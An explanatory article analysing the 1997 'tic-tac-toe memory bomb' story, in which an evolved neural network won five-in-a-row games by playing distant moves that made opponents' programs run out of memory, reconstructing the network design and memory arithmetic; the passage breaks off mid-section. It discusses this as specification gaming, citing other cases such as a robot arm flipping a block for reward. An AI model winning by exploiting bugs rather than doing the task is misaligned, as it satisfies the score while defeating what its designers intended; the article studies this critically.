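# The tic-tac-toe program that won by crashing opponents with far-off moves

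## What the story says

The "tic-tac-toe memory bomb" is a story about a computer program that won games of five-in-a-row by making its opponents crash. The program, an artificial neural network, was entered in a class competition at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. It placed its mark extremely far from the other marks, and the opposing programs ran out of memory when they tried to store a board big enough to include it. According to the story, this trick emerged while an evolutionary method was improving the network, without anyone designing it.

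The story comes from one paragraph of fewer than 200 words in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes that researchers sent in after an open call. The journal *Artificial Life* published the collection in 2020.

According to the story, Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate AI class in 1997 whose capstone project was a five-in-a-row competition between programs on an infinitely large board. Students could use any technique, and most submitted programs that searched through possible moves, the usual method for such games. One entry was a neural network built with SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution), a method from Miikkulainen's group that had been used for the board game Othello. The network took the board as its input and gave its move as its output. It encoded moves using units with an exponential function,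 which allowed a very broad range of coordinates, so it could choose a cell very far from any mark. As the networks evolved, those that made such a far-off move right away won a lot of games. The reason, discovered afterwards, was that the other programs had enlarged their stored boards to include the distant cell, run out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

Lehman and colleagues call the far-off moves "non-existent", which is puzzling because every empty cell is open to play on a board without edges. They probably mean that the cells did not yet exist in the other programs' memory. If the rules had forbidden such moves, the wins would be harder to explain, because a referee could have rejected the moves.

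### The game and the usual way to program it

Five-in-a-row, or gomoku, resembles tic-tac-toe on a larger board. *A Scalable Neural Network Architecture for Board Games* describes the usual version, in which two players take turns placing stones on a Go board and the first to connect five in a row, column or diagonal wins. Unlike a Go board, the class's board had no edges, so a program could name any cell by a pair of whole numbers, counted from some starting point.

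Good play in this kind of game happens close to the marks already on the board. Communications of the ACM's *Open Field Tic-Tac-Toe* works through a quicker version, also on an infinite board, in which four in a row wins. By the second move the first player has two marks side by side. The opponent has to block at once, because three marks with both ends open can't be stopped. If the opponent closes one end, the first player puts the fourth mark on the other. After the block, the first player makes a fork, a mark that forms a pair in each of two directions, and the opponent can deal with only one. The first player extends the other to an open three and wins on the fifth turn.

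A mark a million cells away neither blocks nor extends any line in play, so it amounts to passing. In the four-in-a-row version, a first player who opened with such a move would hand the forced win to the opponent. Five-in-a-row takes longer to win, but a far-off move still wastes a turn. By any ordinary standard the network in the story was playing terribly, so its wins need explaining.

The search-based entries worked differently from the network. Their standard method is minimax. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line, then works backwards to find a value for each move it could make now. In doing so, it assumes that it will always pick the move with the highest score for itself and that the opponent will always pick the one with the lowest.

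On the ordinary three-by-three board, a computer can carry this through to the end of the game. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) puts the number of positions below 3⁹, or 19,683, since each of the nine cells is empty or holds one of two marks. It also notes that exact minimax evaluation is infeasible in games with very many positions or moves. An infinite board is an extreme case, because a program could never finish listing its possible first moves. The program has to search only part of the board, stop after a few turns, and judge the positions it reaches by a rule of thumb, such as how many open lines each side has.

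Lehman and colleagues do not describe the 1997 search programs any further. *Homework 1* (Miikkulainen, 2000), an assignment from Miikkulainen's AI class three years later, gives a fair idea of the type, although it used a different game. Students had to write a program that played connect-four on an infinite grid, with a board representation and scoring rules that worked without edges. The program had to choose moves using minimax with alpha-beta pruning, which skips any line of play that cannot change the final choice. It had to search one turn ahead, then two, then three, and so on, and return the best move found so far before time ran out. The programs then competed in a tournament.

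The part of such a program that matters for the memory bomb is the first one, the stored board. In 2000 the class shared an interface program that kept its own copy of the board, but Miikkulainen and the teaching assistant, Marshall Mayberry, told students in messages to the class that they could keep their own version for efficiency (Miikkulainen and Mayberry, 2000). If the 1997 competition worked similarly, each student had to decide how to store an endless board in finite memory. A poor choice would do no harm as long as both players kept their marks close together.

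### The network and how it evolved

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, describe neural networks as layers of interconnected processing units, loosely inspired by the brain. The "units", or neurons, are small pieces of arithmetic. Each one multiplies the numbers coming in by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

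output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and f is the activation function. A network for a board game might receive 1 for each cell with its own mark, −1 for each cell with an opponent's mark and 0 for each empty cell. The program reads the output of the last layer as a move, and the network does not have to look ahead. In the 1997 entry, f was an exponential function for the units that encoded the move, so a modest sum could produce a very large coordinate.

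A network's weights determine how it plays, and neuroevolution searches for good ones with a method borrowed from animal breeding. Lehman and colleagues describe the general recipe as replication, variation and selection, all inside a computer. The program copies a data structure that serves as a genome and makes random changes to the copies. It then scores every candidate with a fitness function, an automatic measure of what the researcher wants, and uses the high scorers to produce the next generation. To evolve a walking robot, for instance, a researcher might use the distance each robot covers before it falls. SANE varies the recipe by evolving single neurons and combining them into networks.

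The obvious measure of fitness in a game is success against an opponent. In *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, Lubberts and Miikkulainen note that researchers usually measure this by playing the networks against existing opponents. This can work well. In *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen used SANE to evolve networks on a nine-by-nine Go board with no prior knowledge of the game. Within a few hundred generations, SANE produced networks that could defeat a simple computer opponent.

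An Othello experiment from the same group is closer in spirit to the story. In *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies*, Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1995) set their networks against a search program that played a positional strategy. The networks evolved a subtler one, the mobility strategy, which tournament players favour and people find very hard to learn. It spread because it won against that opponent, without anyone having put it into the networks.

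A far-off move could spread for the same reason. Random variation produces a network whose first move lands at some huge coordinate, the opponent crashes, and the fitness function records a win regardless of how it came about. Lehman and colleagues write that "evolution discovered" the move, but this need not mean that any part of the process represented the opponent's memory or aimed at it.

### Specification gaming

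Behaviour of this kind is now called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a similar working definition, under which an action counts as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation.

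The memory bomb fits reasonably well. The literal objective was to win games, and the far-off move won them without any need for skill at five-in-a-row. It differs from the Lego block case, where the reward itself was badly chosen. Counting wins is a sensible way to score a game player, and the fault was in the opponents' software. Dharna and colleagues separate these kinds of cases in their collection, with gamed training signals in one group and broken constraints of the training environment in another. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues similarly filed the memory bomb with stories about software bugs that evolution exposes, and kept a separate category for misspecified fitness functions.

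Krakovna and colleagues still count exploited bugs as specification gaming, because the designer has relied on a false assumption, often one the designer never considered. Here the assumption would be that an opponent can always handle a legal move.

The intention is somewhat uncertain. The task in the competition was to beat the other programs, and a student might have been delighted to do it this way. Describing the tactic as specification gaming assumes that the student, or the class, wanted a program that was good at five-in-a-row. That is a natural assumption about an AI course, but Lehman and colleagues never state it.

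### What the account leaves out

Lehman and colleagues do not name the student who made the network. They do not give the number of entries or games, so "a lot of wins" could describe a long tournament or a couple of dozen matches. They report no coordinates for the moves, which matters because a board a billion cells wide needs far more memory than one a thousand cells wide. They also do not say what machines the programs ran on or how much memory those machines had.

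The account also does not identify the training opponents. Selection could favour the far-off move only if some program crashed while the network was still evolving, and that program could have been a classmate's entry or something the student wrote for practice. It is therefore unclear whether the many wins came during training, in the competition itself, or both.

Lehman and colleagues do not give the final standings either. They write that the trick led to many wins, which doesn't mean the program won the tournament. An entry could crash every opponent that stored its board badly and still lose to the few that could handle distant moves, especially after wasting its opening move.

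Anyone can test parts of the story. Arithmetic can show whether an exponential output unit can produce a huge coordinate, and how much memory a given way of storing the board would then need. A programmer could also recreate the contest, with a few search programs that enlarge their boards on demand and a population of evolving networks, and see whether far-off moves take over. The story would be doubtful if they never did under any reasonable set-up, but seeing them take over would show only that it could have happened.

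Confirming the story would take records or witnesses to establish that the 1997 class held this competition, that an evolved network took part, and how many games it won. They would also have to show why the opponents crashed. A program that receives a very large coordinate can fail in ways other than the one in the story, such as running out of time or mishandling a number too big for its format, and all of these would look like the same forfeit on a score sheet. Telling them apart would require the error messages, the code, or the recollection of someone who looked into the crashes at the time.

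## How the network could name a distant square

A network can play a far-off move only if its outputs can represent one. The board-game networks that Miikkulainen's group published in the 1990s could not, because each output stood for one cell on a fixed-size board. According to Lehman and colleagues, the 1997 entry followed the group's SANE method but encoded its moves in a new way.

### How SANE builds a network

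SANE evolves a population of single neurons and a second population of "blueprints", which are lists of neurons to combine into a network. Richards and colleagues describe the method in detail in their Go paper, published in 1998, the year after the class. The paper is therefore a good guide to what a student at Austin could have worked from.

They turned to evolution because a game gives little feedback. Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to a known right answer. In Go, this would require knowing the best move in every position. Normally only the final result is available, and it is hard to tell which moves deserve credit for a win. SANE avoids this problem by scoring each network on whole games.

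The networks have input units that hold the board position, a middle layer of hidden neurons, and output units that give the move. SANE evolves the hidden neurons. Each one is a short list of connections, and each connection has a weight and a label that identifies an input or output unit. In the Go experiments, every neuron had 12 connections, in any mix of inputs and outputs.

Lubberts and Miikkulainen give a small example of such a neuron, with weights of −0.4 for unit 1, 1.2 for unit 2, −1.0 for unit 4 and 0.3 for unit 5. Suppose that units 1 and 2 are inputs and units 4 and 5 are outputs. With the activation function from the Go paper, the neuron computes

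a = σ(−0.4x₁ + 1.2x₂), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The function σ is a sigmoid, which maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.8 and a is about 0.69. The neuron then adds 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.21, to unit 5 and subtracts 0.69 from unit 4. Other neurons also contribute to the same outputs.

The program assembles a network by looking up the neurons on a blueprint's list and using them as the hidden layer. For a nine-by-nine board, Richards and colleagues kept 4,000 neurons and 200 blueprints, with 500 neurons in each network. So 200 networks played in each generation, and each neuron took part in 25 of them on average.

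Each network plays several games, and its fitness is its total margin in points over the opponent. The blueprint receives this fitness directly. A neuron can't play a game alone, so its fitness is the average for all the networks it was in. A neuron in two networks that scored +10.5 and −7.5 would have a fitness of 1.5. Lubberts and Miikkulainen later added up the scores of a neuron's five best networks instead, so being in some bad networks as well didn't lower a good neuron's fitness.

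The program then ranks the neurons and the blueprints separately. It breeds from the top 25% of the neurons and the top 15% of the blueprints, pairing each with another from its own top group. It uses one-point crossover, cutting both parents' lists at the same place and swapping the ends to produce two offspring. The offspring replace the worst members of the population.

The algorithm then makes random changes to the neurons and blueprints. Richards and colleagues give the mutation rate for neurons as 1% in one part of the paper and 0.1% in another. In each blueprint, about 1% of the entries switch to a random neuron. An entry for a neuron that has just bred also has a 50% chance of switching to one of its offspring, to test new neurons quickly in networks that already work. The neurons stay varied because a good network needs several different types of them.

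In the Go experiments, the networks played against Wally, a simple program with freely available source code. Richards and colleagues measured how many generations it took to evolve a network that beat Wally in 75% of games when moving first. The average was 20 generations on a five-by-five board, 50 on seven-by-seven and 260 on nine-by-nine, where a run could take five days of computing. They estimated that the full 19-by-19 board might require tens of thousands of generations and more than a year.

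### One output per cell

The Go networks had two inputs and one output for every point on the board. One input was on if the point held a black stone, and the other if it held a white stone. A nine-by-nine board therefore took 162 inputs and 81 outputs. Each output was a number, and a larger number meant a better move. *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies Through Evolutionary Neural Networks* (Moriarty and Miikkulainen, 1995) used the same arrangement for Othello, with 128 inputs and 64 outputs. The Othello program played the legal move with the highest output, so the networks never had to learn which moves were legal. This sped up evolution a great deal.

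With this design, even a terrible move lands on the board. Richards and colleagues report that their untrained networks tended to open on the outer lines because 56 of the 81 points are there. Those networks lost, and later generations opened near the centre. A bad opening could be at most four lines from the centre, because that is where the edge of a nine-by-nine board is.

The design also limits a network to one board size. A network evolved on a nine-by-nine board could not play on a seven-by-seven one, and Richards and colleagues suggested a representation independent of board size as possible future work. An infinite board would need infinitely many outputs. Even covering the cells within 1,000 of the starting point in each direction would take 2,001 × 2,001 outputs, or about four million. A SANE network with 500 neurons and 12 connections per neuron has only 6,000 connections, so nearly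 all of those outputs would be unconnected.

A student could have kept one output per cell by using a small window that moved with the play. This would suit five-in-a-row, since the useful moves are close to existing marks, but the network could never have played a far-off move. Lehman and colleagues mention "a broad range of coordinate values", which suggests that the 1997 entry's outputs gave the coordinates directly. One output for the column and one for the row could then be enough for a board of any size.

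### The exponential output unit

The simplest coordinate output would be linear, like the output units in the Go networks. It multiplies each hidden neuron's activation by a weight and adds up the results, and the program rounds the total to a whole number. Suppose that 30 hidden neurons connect to the column output, each with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 1. The total is 15, so the network plays in column 15. For the same neurons to reach column one million, each weight would have to be about 67,000.

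An exponential output unit uses the total as an exponent instead. Lehman and colleagues give no formula, so the following is a reconstruction:

coordinate = sign × round(eᶻ)

Here z is the total input to the output unit, e is about 2.718, and the sign is +1 or −1. Because eᶻ is always positive, the sign has to come from elsewhere, perhaps another output unit. The table compares this formula with a linear unit, and its last column gives the size of the coordinate after a small increase in z.

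| z | Linear unit | Exponential unit | Exponential unit at z + 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 148 | 164 |
| 10 | 10 | about 22,000 | about 24,300 |
| 15 | 15 | about 3.3 million | about 3.6 million |

Adding 1 to z multiplies the coordinate by about 2.7, and adding 2.3 multiplies it by ten. A z of 13.8 gives a coordinate of about one million. With the same weights, the 30 neurons that led to column 15 with a linear unit would now lead to column 3.3 million.

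The unit loses precision as the distance grows. Around z = 2, a change of 0.1 moves the mark to the neighbouring cell, but around z = 10 the same change moves it by more than 2,000 cells. This is a reasonable trade-off for a game played mostly near the starting point, when nobody knows in advance how far it will spread. That may be why Lehman and colleagues call the encoding "clever". They describe the ability to make far-off moves as a byproduct.

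Other formulas would also fit the description. For example, the student could have subtracted one exponential unit from another, which gives negative coordinates without a separate sign. The exact numbers in the table would change, but any formula with the total in the exponent grows in much the same way.

The network's own software may have limited how distant a move could be. At a z of about 21.5, the coordinate passes 2,147,483,647, the largest number a signed 32-bit integer can hold. If the program stored coordinates in that format, it could have garbled a move beyond that limit before the opponent received it.

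In the Go design, every input is 0 on an empty board, so every hidden neuron has an activation of σ(0) = 0.5, whatever its input weights are. The total z is then half the sum of the weights leading into the output unit. If the 1997 entry worked like this, a given network would always have opened on the same cell when it moved first. If those output weights added up to 30, that cell would have been 3.3 million columns away.

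Lehman and colleagues write that the successful networks made the far-off move "right away". That fits this explanation, since the move would not depend on the position. If the opponent moved first, the board would have one mark on it. But each neuron in the Go design connects to only a dozen units, so a single mark would affect few neurons and might not change z by much.

### Inputs and occupied cells

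The network's input is less clear. Lehman and colleagues write only that the network received "a board representation". The board was unbounded, but a network has a fixed number of inputs, so the student must have left out part of the board or compressed it.

One solution is to show the network only a fixed-size window of the board. With two inputs per cell, a 19-by-19 window takes 722 inputs. Richards and colleagues considered partial views for larger Go boards and warned that they tend to weaken play, because distant stones can decide a local fight. Their example is the ladder, a chase that can cross the whole board and whose outcome depends on what is at the far end. A partial view should do less harm in five-in-a-row, because a winning line is only five cells long.

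The student would also have had to decide where to put the window. If it stayed around the starting point, the network would never have received its own far-off mark as input, and would have played on as though it had skipped a turn. If the window followed the latest mark, a far-off move would have left it almost empty. The student might instead have fed in the coordinates of the last few marks as numbers, without using a window. The choice would have affected how well the network played only against programs that didn't crash on the first move.

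How the program handled occupied cells is also unclear. The Othello player could fall back on its next-highest output if the best one was illegal, but a single pair of coordinates gives no second choice. The student's program would have needed some rule for occupied cells, such as moving to the nearest empty one or accepting a loss.

With the reconstructed formula, networks would often choose occupied cells. Any z below about 0.4 gives a coordinate of 0 or ±1, so many different networks would choose the same few cells around the starting point. Far-off cells are almost always empty, so if the program counted choosing an occupied cell as a loss, far-off moves would have had a second advantage besides crashing opponents.

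### The Othello references

Lehman and colleagues describe the entry as based on "the SANE neuroevolution approach for playing Othello" and cite two papers. The first, Moriarty and Miikkulainen's 1995 Othello paper, used a marker-based encoding rather than SANE. In that encoding, one long chromosome describes a complete network.

Each chromosome in that experiment was a string of 5,000 whole numbers between −128 and 127. A number that left a remainder of 1 when divided by 25 could mark the start of a neuron's description, and one that left a remainder of 2 could mark the end. The numbers in between listed the neuron's connections in groups of three. For example, 82, 3, −5 stood for a connection from input unit 3 with a weight of −5. Evolution could therefore change the number of neurons and their connections, as well as the weights. The population consisted of 50 complete networks, and the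 best 12 bred in each generation.

Moriarty and Miikkulainen found that within 100 generations the best of these networks beat a random-moving opponent 97% of the time. They then evolved the networks against a program that searched three levels ahead, and after 2,000 generations the best were winning 70% of their games. A comparison population with a fixed network structure reached a win rate of only 7% against the same program. David Shaman, the 1993 world Othello champion, studied the games and compared the network to a player who had just learned about mobility and usually chose the right type of move, but only occasionally the best one. Moriarty and Miikkulainen considered the marker-based encoding crucial to the result.

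The second reference is *Forming Neural Networks through Efficient and Adaptive Co-Evolution*, which the same two researchers published in 1997. This one is about SANE, and Lubberts and Miikkulainen cite it as a source for the method, but they cite the 1995 paper for SANE's record in Othello.

So the mix-up is older than the 2018 collection. Richards and colleagues also list the 1995 paper among the successes of SANE, and Miikkulainen co-authored all three papers that link it to SANE. *Evolving Board-Game Players with Genetic Programming* (Benbassat and Sipper, 2011) correctly describes the 1995 player as marker-based and not using search. Miikkulainen himself distinguishes the two methods in *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a chapter of a recent book. He credits the marker-based encoding to Brad Fullmer, an undergraduate who began the work in 1991, and SANE to Moriarty, who took up the topic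 about a year later.

*Evolving Neural Networks to Focus Minimax Search* describes another of the group's Othello systems, which Moriarty and Miikkulainen also built with marker-based chromosomes. Its networks selected which moves a minimax program would examine, rather than choosing moves themselves.

There may still have been a SANE player for Othello. Richards and colleagues cite two other works on the subject, Moriarty's 1997 dissertation and a book chapter by Moriarty and Miikkulainen. If either describes one, Lehman and colleagues were right about the method and only cited the wrong paper. The five-in-a-row entry may also have grown out of the marker-based player, and someone later remembered it as SANE. In that case, it would not have had a separate population of neurons or shared credit between them. The exponential output unit would work the same way in either kind of network.

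## Why a far-off move could exhaust an opponent's memory

The network's program can play a far-off move by sending just two large numbers. The opponent's program then has to record the mark, which takes an amount of memory that depends on how it stores the board. The crashes suggest that the opponents' programs stored every square, including empty ones, and enlarged the board to fit new moves. But Lehman and colleagues don't describe the code, so any step-by-step account is a reconstruction.

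### From a coordinate to a crash

A dense board has a memory slot for every cell, empty or not. This works well for ordinary gomoku. *Gomoku*, an analysis of the game for programmers (Piazzo, Scarpiniti and Baccarelli, 2021), gives the typical board size as 15 by 15 or 19 by 19, so a program needs at most 361 slots and can set them all aside before the game starts.

On an unbounded board, the array has to grow. Suppose there is one mark at (0, 0) and the network replies at (10,000, 10,000). The opponent's program finds that this cell is outside its array, so it requests memory for the smallest rectangle that holds both marks, which is 10,001 cells wide and 10,001 high. If the request succeeds, the program copies the old board into the new array and continues. If the request fails and the student wrote no code for that case, the program stops without making a move.

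The amount of memory it needs is

memory = width × height × bytes per cell × copies held

One byte per cell is more than enough to record whether it is empty, X or O. A student who used ordinary 32-bit integers would have needed four bytes per cell. The number of copies is 1 if the program keeps a single board. The table shows the memory needed for several replies to a mark at (0, 0).

| Reply | Cells in the array | At one byte per cell | At four bytes per cell |
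|---|---|---|---|
| (1,000, 1,000) | about 1 million | 1 MB | 4 MB |
| (10,000, 10,000) | about 100 million | 100 MB | 400 MB |
| (100,000, 100,000) | about 10 billion | 10 GB | 40 GB |
| (1,000,000, 0), rectangular array | about 1 million | 1 MB | 4 MB |
| (1,000,000, 0), square array | about 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 4,000 GB |

A move ten times as far along the diagonal takes a hundred times the memory. A move at (100,000, 100,000) needs 10 GB even at one byte per cell. A program with 32-bit addresses can refer to only about 4.3 GB, so it could not hold that board in memory no matter how much the machine had.

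The memory needed also depends on the direction of the move. A mark a million columns away in the same row as the first needs an array only one cell high, which takes 1 to 4 MB. If the program keeps its board square, perhaps because the student used a single variable for its size, the same move needs a trillion cells. An array that started as 19 by 19, with (0, 0) in the middle, and grew only sideways would end up with 19 million cells, or 76 MB at four bytes each.

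### How much memory the machines had

Records from other universities give a rough idea of the computers the class might have used. Purdue University's *Undergraduate Lab (2)*, a course slide from about 1997, lists 25 workstations with 32 MB of memory each. The University of Wisconsin's *Computing Facilities*, from around the same time, describes a research cluster of 40 Sun workstations with 64 MB each and calls this enough to run large programs. The PCs in a newer cluster there had 128 MB.

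On a 64 MB machine, a single board at one byte per cell fills the memory when the far-off move is about 8,000 cells away in both directions. At four bytes per cell, 4,000 cells are enough. With 32 MB, the distances are about 5,700 cells at one byte per cell and 2,800 at four. With 128 MB, they are about 11,300 and 5,700. The exponential output unit reconstructed earlier reaches all these distances with z between about 7.9 and 9.3.

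Filling the memory would not necessarily have crashed the program, because operating systems can move part of a program's data to disk. A program with a 100 MB board might have kept running on a 64 MB machine, though slowly. The Wisconsin cluster's workstations each had 2 GB of local disk space. A board extended to (50,000, 50,000) would need 2.5 GB at one byte per cell, which is more than one of those machines had in memory and disk combined.

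Acharya and Setia (1998) studied whether programs could borrow idle memory from other workstations on a network. They simulated five data-intensive applications that used between 0.5 and 5 GB. A classmate's tic-tac-toe program would have needed twice as much as the largest of these to handle a mark at (100,000, 100,000).

A limit in the programming language could have stopped a program even earlier. The language of the 1997 entries isn't known, but the same course used Lisp in 2000. UT Austin's *How to Load and Run Allegro Common LISP (v5.0)* shows that the university had Allegro on its Sun machines, and its *Using Lisp on Local Machines* covers version 6.0. According to Franz Inc.'s manual page *short-array-total-size-limit* (2012), 32-bit versions before 7.0 limited arrays to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If that is a count of cells, an array could hold a square board of at most 4,096 by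 4,096.

Under this limit, a move at (10,000, 10,000) would have made the program fail with an array-size error, however much memory was free. The student would still have seen the program stop when it tried to enlarge its board, and someone describing the event 20 years later could easily have remembered that as running out of memory.

More memory makes the trick only slightly harder. Gomocup, a tournament for gomoku programs, sets a memory limit of 350 MB, which is ample because its boards have a fixed size. On an unbounded board, a move at (19,000, 19,000) would push a program that stores every cell past that limit, even at one byte per cell. A computer with 16 GB has about 250 times the memory of the Wisconsin workstations, so the move has to be about 16 times as far away. The exponential output unit can reach that distance by raising z by only 2.8.

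### Copies, candidate moves and time-outs

A search program has to try out moves before playing one. It can place a mark on its one board, look at the result and remove the mark, which needs no extra memory. Or it can make a new copy of the board for each move it tries, which is easier to get right but multiplies the memory it uses.

If the far-off move is at (1,000, 1,000), a board stored at one byte per cell takes 1 MB. A program that searches four turns ahead and keeps one copy for each turn holds five boards, or 5 MB. If it considers 50 candidate moves at each level and copies the board for all of them before searching any, it holds about 200 boards, or 200 MB, which is more memory than any of the Purdue or Wisconsin lab machines had.

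A simple program might also fail by running too slowly if it treats every empty cell in its array as a possible move. On the board just described, it would have about a million candidates. If it could score 100,000 positions a second, looking one turn ahead would take ten seconds. At best, alpha-beta pruning would reduce a two-turn search to about two million positions, which would take 20 seconds, and a three-turn search to about a trillion, which would take nearly four months.

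A program in this situation is still running, but if the competition has a time limit, it will lose if it answers too late. In the 2000 course, for example, Miikkulainen and Mayberry planned to start with a limit of two minutes, and a late move lost the game. A program could miss the deadline if it checks the clock only after finishing each search depth. Checking throughout the search would let it answer in time, but it would play badly because it would spend nearly all its time on cells where nothing was happening.

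The causes of time-outs and crashes can also overlap. In a 32-bit Lisp, a list of coordinate pairs takes at least 16 bytes per pair, so the list of a million candidates would need 16 MB, several times as much as the board. For a move at (10,000, 10,000), the list would take 1.6 GB. A board too large for RAM may also be stored partly on disk, which may make searching it so slow that the program times out before it can crash.

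Time-outs may be more common than crashes in student competitions. UC Irvine's *Tournament Results* (2022) reports on a contest between programs from a class. Of the entries that compiled, 32 were disqualified, most for taking too long or choosing invalid moves and only a handful for crashing. This is only weak evidence about a different contest 25 years earlier.

### Boards that could handle the move

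A sparse board stores only the occupied cells, for instance in a hash table, which lets a program look up a mark by its coordinates. Its memory use depends on the number of marks:

memory = number of marks × bytes per entry

At 40 bytes per entry, 100 marks take 4,000 bytes, whether they are side by side or a billion cells apart. To check for a win, the program starts at the latest mark and looks up its neighbours along each line.

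A program can leave out the empty space without playing any worse. Piazzo and colleagues base their analysis on "blocks" of five consecutive cells in a line, since a player wins by filling one. Each cell on an unbounded board belongs to 20 blocks, five in each of four directions. Together these blocks include only 32 other cells, none more than four steps away.

A program can keep its list of candidate moves short by considering only cells within two steps of an existing mark. Each mark then adds at most 24 candidates, so a far-off move adds 24 rather than a million.

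To be safe, a program needs to store the board sparsely and avoid searching every cell in the rectangle between the outermost marks. A program with a dense board would run out of memory while enlarging the array, however few candidate moves it considered, and searching the whole rectangle could make it time out even if the board were sparse.

Some students might have used a fixed array, say 100 by 100, and assumed that play would never leave it. If such a program ignored marks outside the array, the far-off move would not crash it, although an opponent could build five in a row there unnoticed. If it tried to store the mark without checking the coordinates, it could crash without requesting more memory. Checking that a move was valid would not have helped a program with a dense board that grew as needed, since the far-off move was legal.

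The network's own program also had to handle the far-off move without running out of memory. Keeping only a small window for the network's input, or a list of recent marks, would have been enough. If it had kept a dense board that grew on demand, it could have crashed before its opponent did. The program that ran the games could have crashed too if it stored the board the same way. In the 2000 tournament, the course staff loaded the players into a single Lisp program. If the 1997 competition worked like that, one player running out of memory could have crashed the whole game.

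### How many programs were vulnerable

For the story to be true, several students must have written dense boards that could grow without limit. Some probably did, because a two-dimensional array is the obvious way to represent a board and is easy to enlarge. LispWorks' *Function ADJUST-ARRAY*, a page from a Common Lisp reference manual, describes a single command that changes an array's dimensions, keeps the contents that still fit and can fill the new cells with a chosen value. A student would have needed a little extra code to handle negative coordinates, because the old contents keep their positions in the array.

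Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. In 2000, Miikkulainen and Mayberry suggested that students check their programs by running them against themselves. Two sensible search programs keep their marks close together, so a dense board might never need more than a few thousand cells. The program would work until an opponent made a far-off move, which is normally a bad one.

Faulty entries are also common in class competitions. The organiser of an AI tournament at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State found bugs in many of the 46 students' players and was not sure how they had got through testing.

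On the other hand, these graduate students knew the board was infinite, which would have led at least some of them to think about distant cells. Hash tables were a familiar tool, and the interface program for the 2000 class used one for part of its record of the game. A student worried about speed would also have had a reason to search only cells near existing marks, although this alone wouldn't have prevented the crash.

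Some of the programs, then, were quite likely vulnerable. Lehman and colleagues write of "the other players" as if nearly all of them were, which is harder to believe if the students worked independently. Shared code could explain why so many programs had the same weakness. The 2000 class could start from a ready-made alpha-beta program, and if the 1997 class had received a board routine with this weakness, many entries would have had it too.

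The wins don't require such a high proportion. If the network had played two games against each of 20 opponents, and six opponents had vulnerable boards, it would have won 12 games through crashes, which someone could reasonably call a lot.

### The first mark as the origin

Whether the trick could work "right away", on the very first move of a game, depends on where the coordinates start.

Suppose the programs agreed on a starting point, and each opponent began with a small array around it. If the network opened at (22,000, 22,000), the opponent would have to extend its array from the starting point to that square. The larger array would have 484 million cells and take up 484 MB at one byte per cell, so the opponent could crash before making a move.

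If the first mark defines the origin, as Miikkulainen specified for the infinite connect-four grid in 2000, the opponent would record the opening mark at (0, 0), whatever numbers the network had produced, and would need only one cell to store it. Even without such a rule, a student could have programmed the array to start at the first mark. In either case, the trick would work only with a second mark far from the first.

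If the opponent moved first, its mark would be the origin and the network's first move would be the second mark on the board, so a far-off move could cause a crash immediately. Piazzo and colleagues note that players often treat a match as two games with the sides swapped, to offset the first player's advantage. The RPI tournament also gave each player a turn at going first, so the network would have moved second in half of its games.

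When the network moved first, it would have had to wait until its second turn to use the trick. Whether the trick worked would depend on how the network's program handled coordinates. If the program also measured from the first mark, the network could output (22,000, 22,000) again, and the new mark would be far from the old one.

If the program kept the original coordinates, the network's output would have to change between its first two moves, because the same pair would name a cell it already occupied. With the reconstructed formula, if z rose by 0.1 from around 10 for both coordinates, the opponent would need an array of 5.4 million cells, which would fit on any of the lab machines at one byte per cell. At z = 12, the same change would move each coordinate by about 17,000 cells, and the array would need 293 MB. A network that opened far enough away could therefore crash its opponent on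 the second turn even if the marks already on the board only slightly affected its output.

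## How evolution could find the trick and why a crash counted as a win

Far-off moves could take over the population only if an opponent crashed during training and the scoring counted the crash as a win.

### Who the network trained against

The student could have trained the networks against classmates' programs, a simple practice opponent, a search program of their own, or other networks from the same population.

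Classmates' programs fit the story best as training opponents, because the networks would have been evolving against the same programs that later crashed. Students in such classes sometimes play their programs against each other before the deadline. In a five-in-a-row assignment, *CS4341 Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Project 2*, Ruiz, Ogden and Kabir (2017) ask students whether they tested their programs against people, themselves or other programs.

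The difficulty is the time needed to play enough games. Moriarty and Miikkulainen scored each Othello network on ten games. At that rate, a population of 200 networks, the size used in the group's Go experiments, would play 2,000 games per generation. If the opponent makes 20 moves a game and takes ten seconds per move, one generation takes more than four and a half days. At a tenth of a second per move, it takes a little over an hour. The student would have had to run the classmates' programs with a much shallower search than they used in the competition.

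Training against a simple practice opponent would have been faster, and the group usually trained its networks this way. In the Othello work, Moriarty and Miikkulainen left the strategic idea of mobility out of the search program to give the networks a weakness to exploit. A practice program with a dense board would also have had a weakness, but by accident. The trick would have worked in the competition only if the classmates' boards had the same flaw, which is likely if everyone started from the same code.

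The student's own search program could have played the same role, but the student was the person most likely to notice the crashes and fix the board.

Training against other networks would not have led evolution to the trick. A network has a fixed number of inputs, so a distant mark doesn't make its program use more memory, and a far-off move only wastes a turn. The group also seems to have started training networks against each other later. Moriarty and Miikkulainen left it to future research in 1995, and Lubberts and Miikkulainen tried it with SANE in 2001.

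The training opponent was therefore most likely either a fast practice program that shared its board code with the other entries, or a few classmates' programs searching only a few moves ahead.

### Finding the move by chance

Selection can favour a far-off move only after some network makes one. The reconstructed exponential output units roughly indicate how often this would happen in a random starting population.

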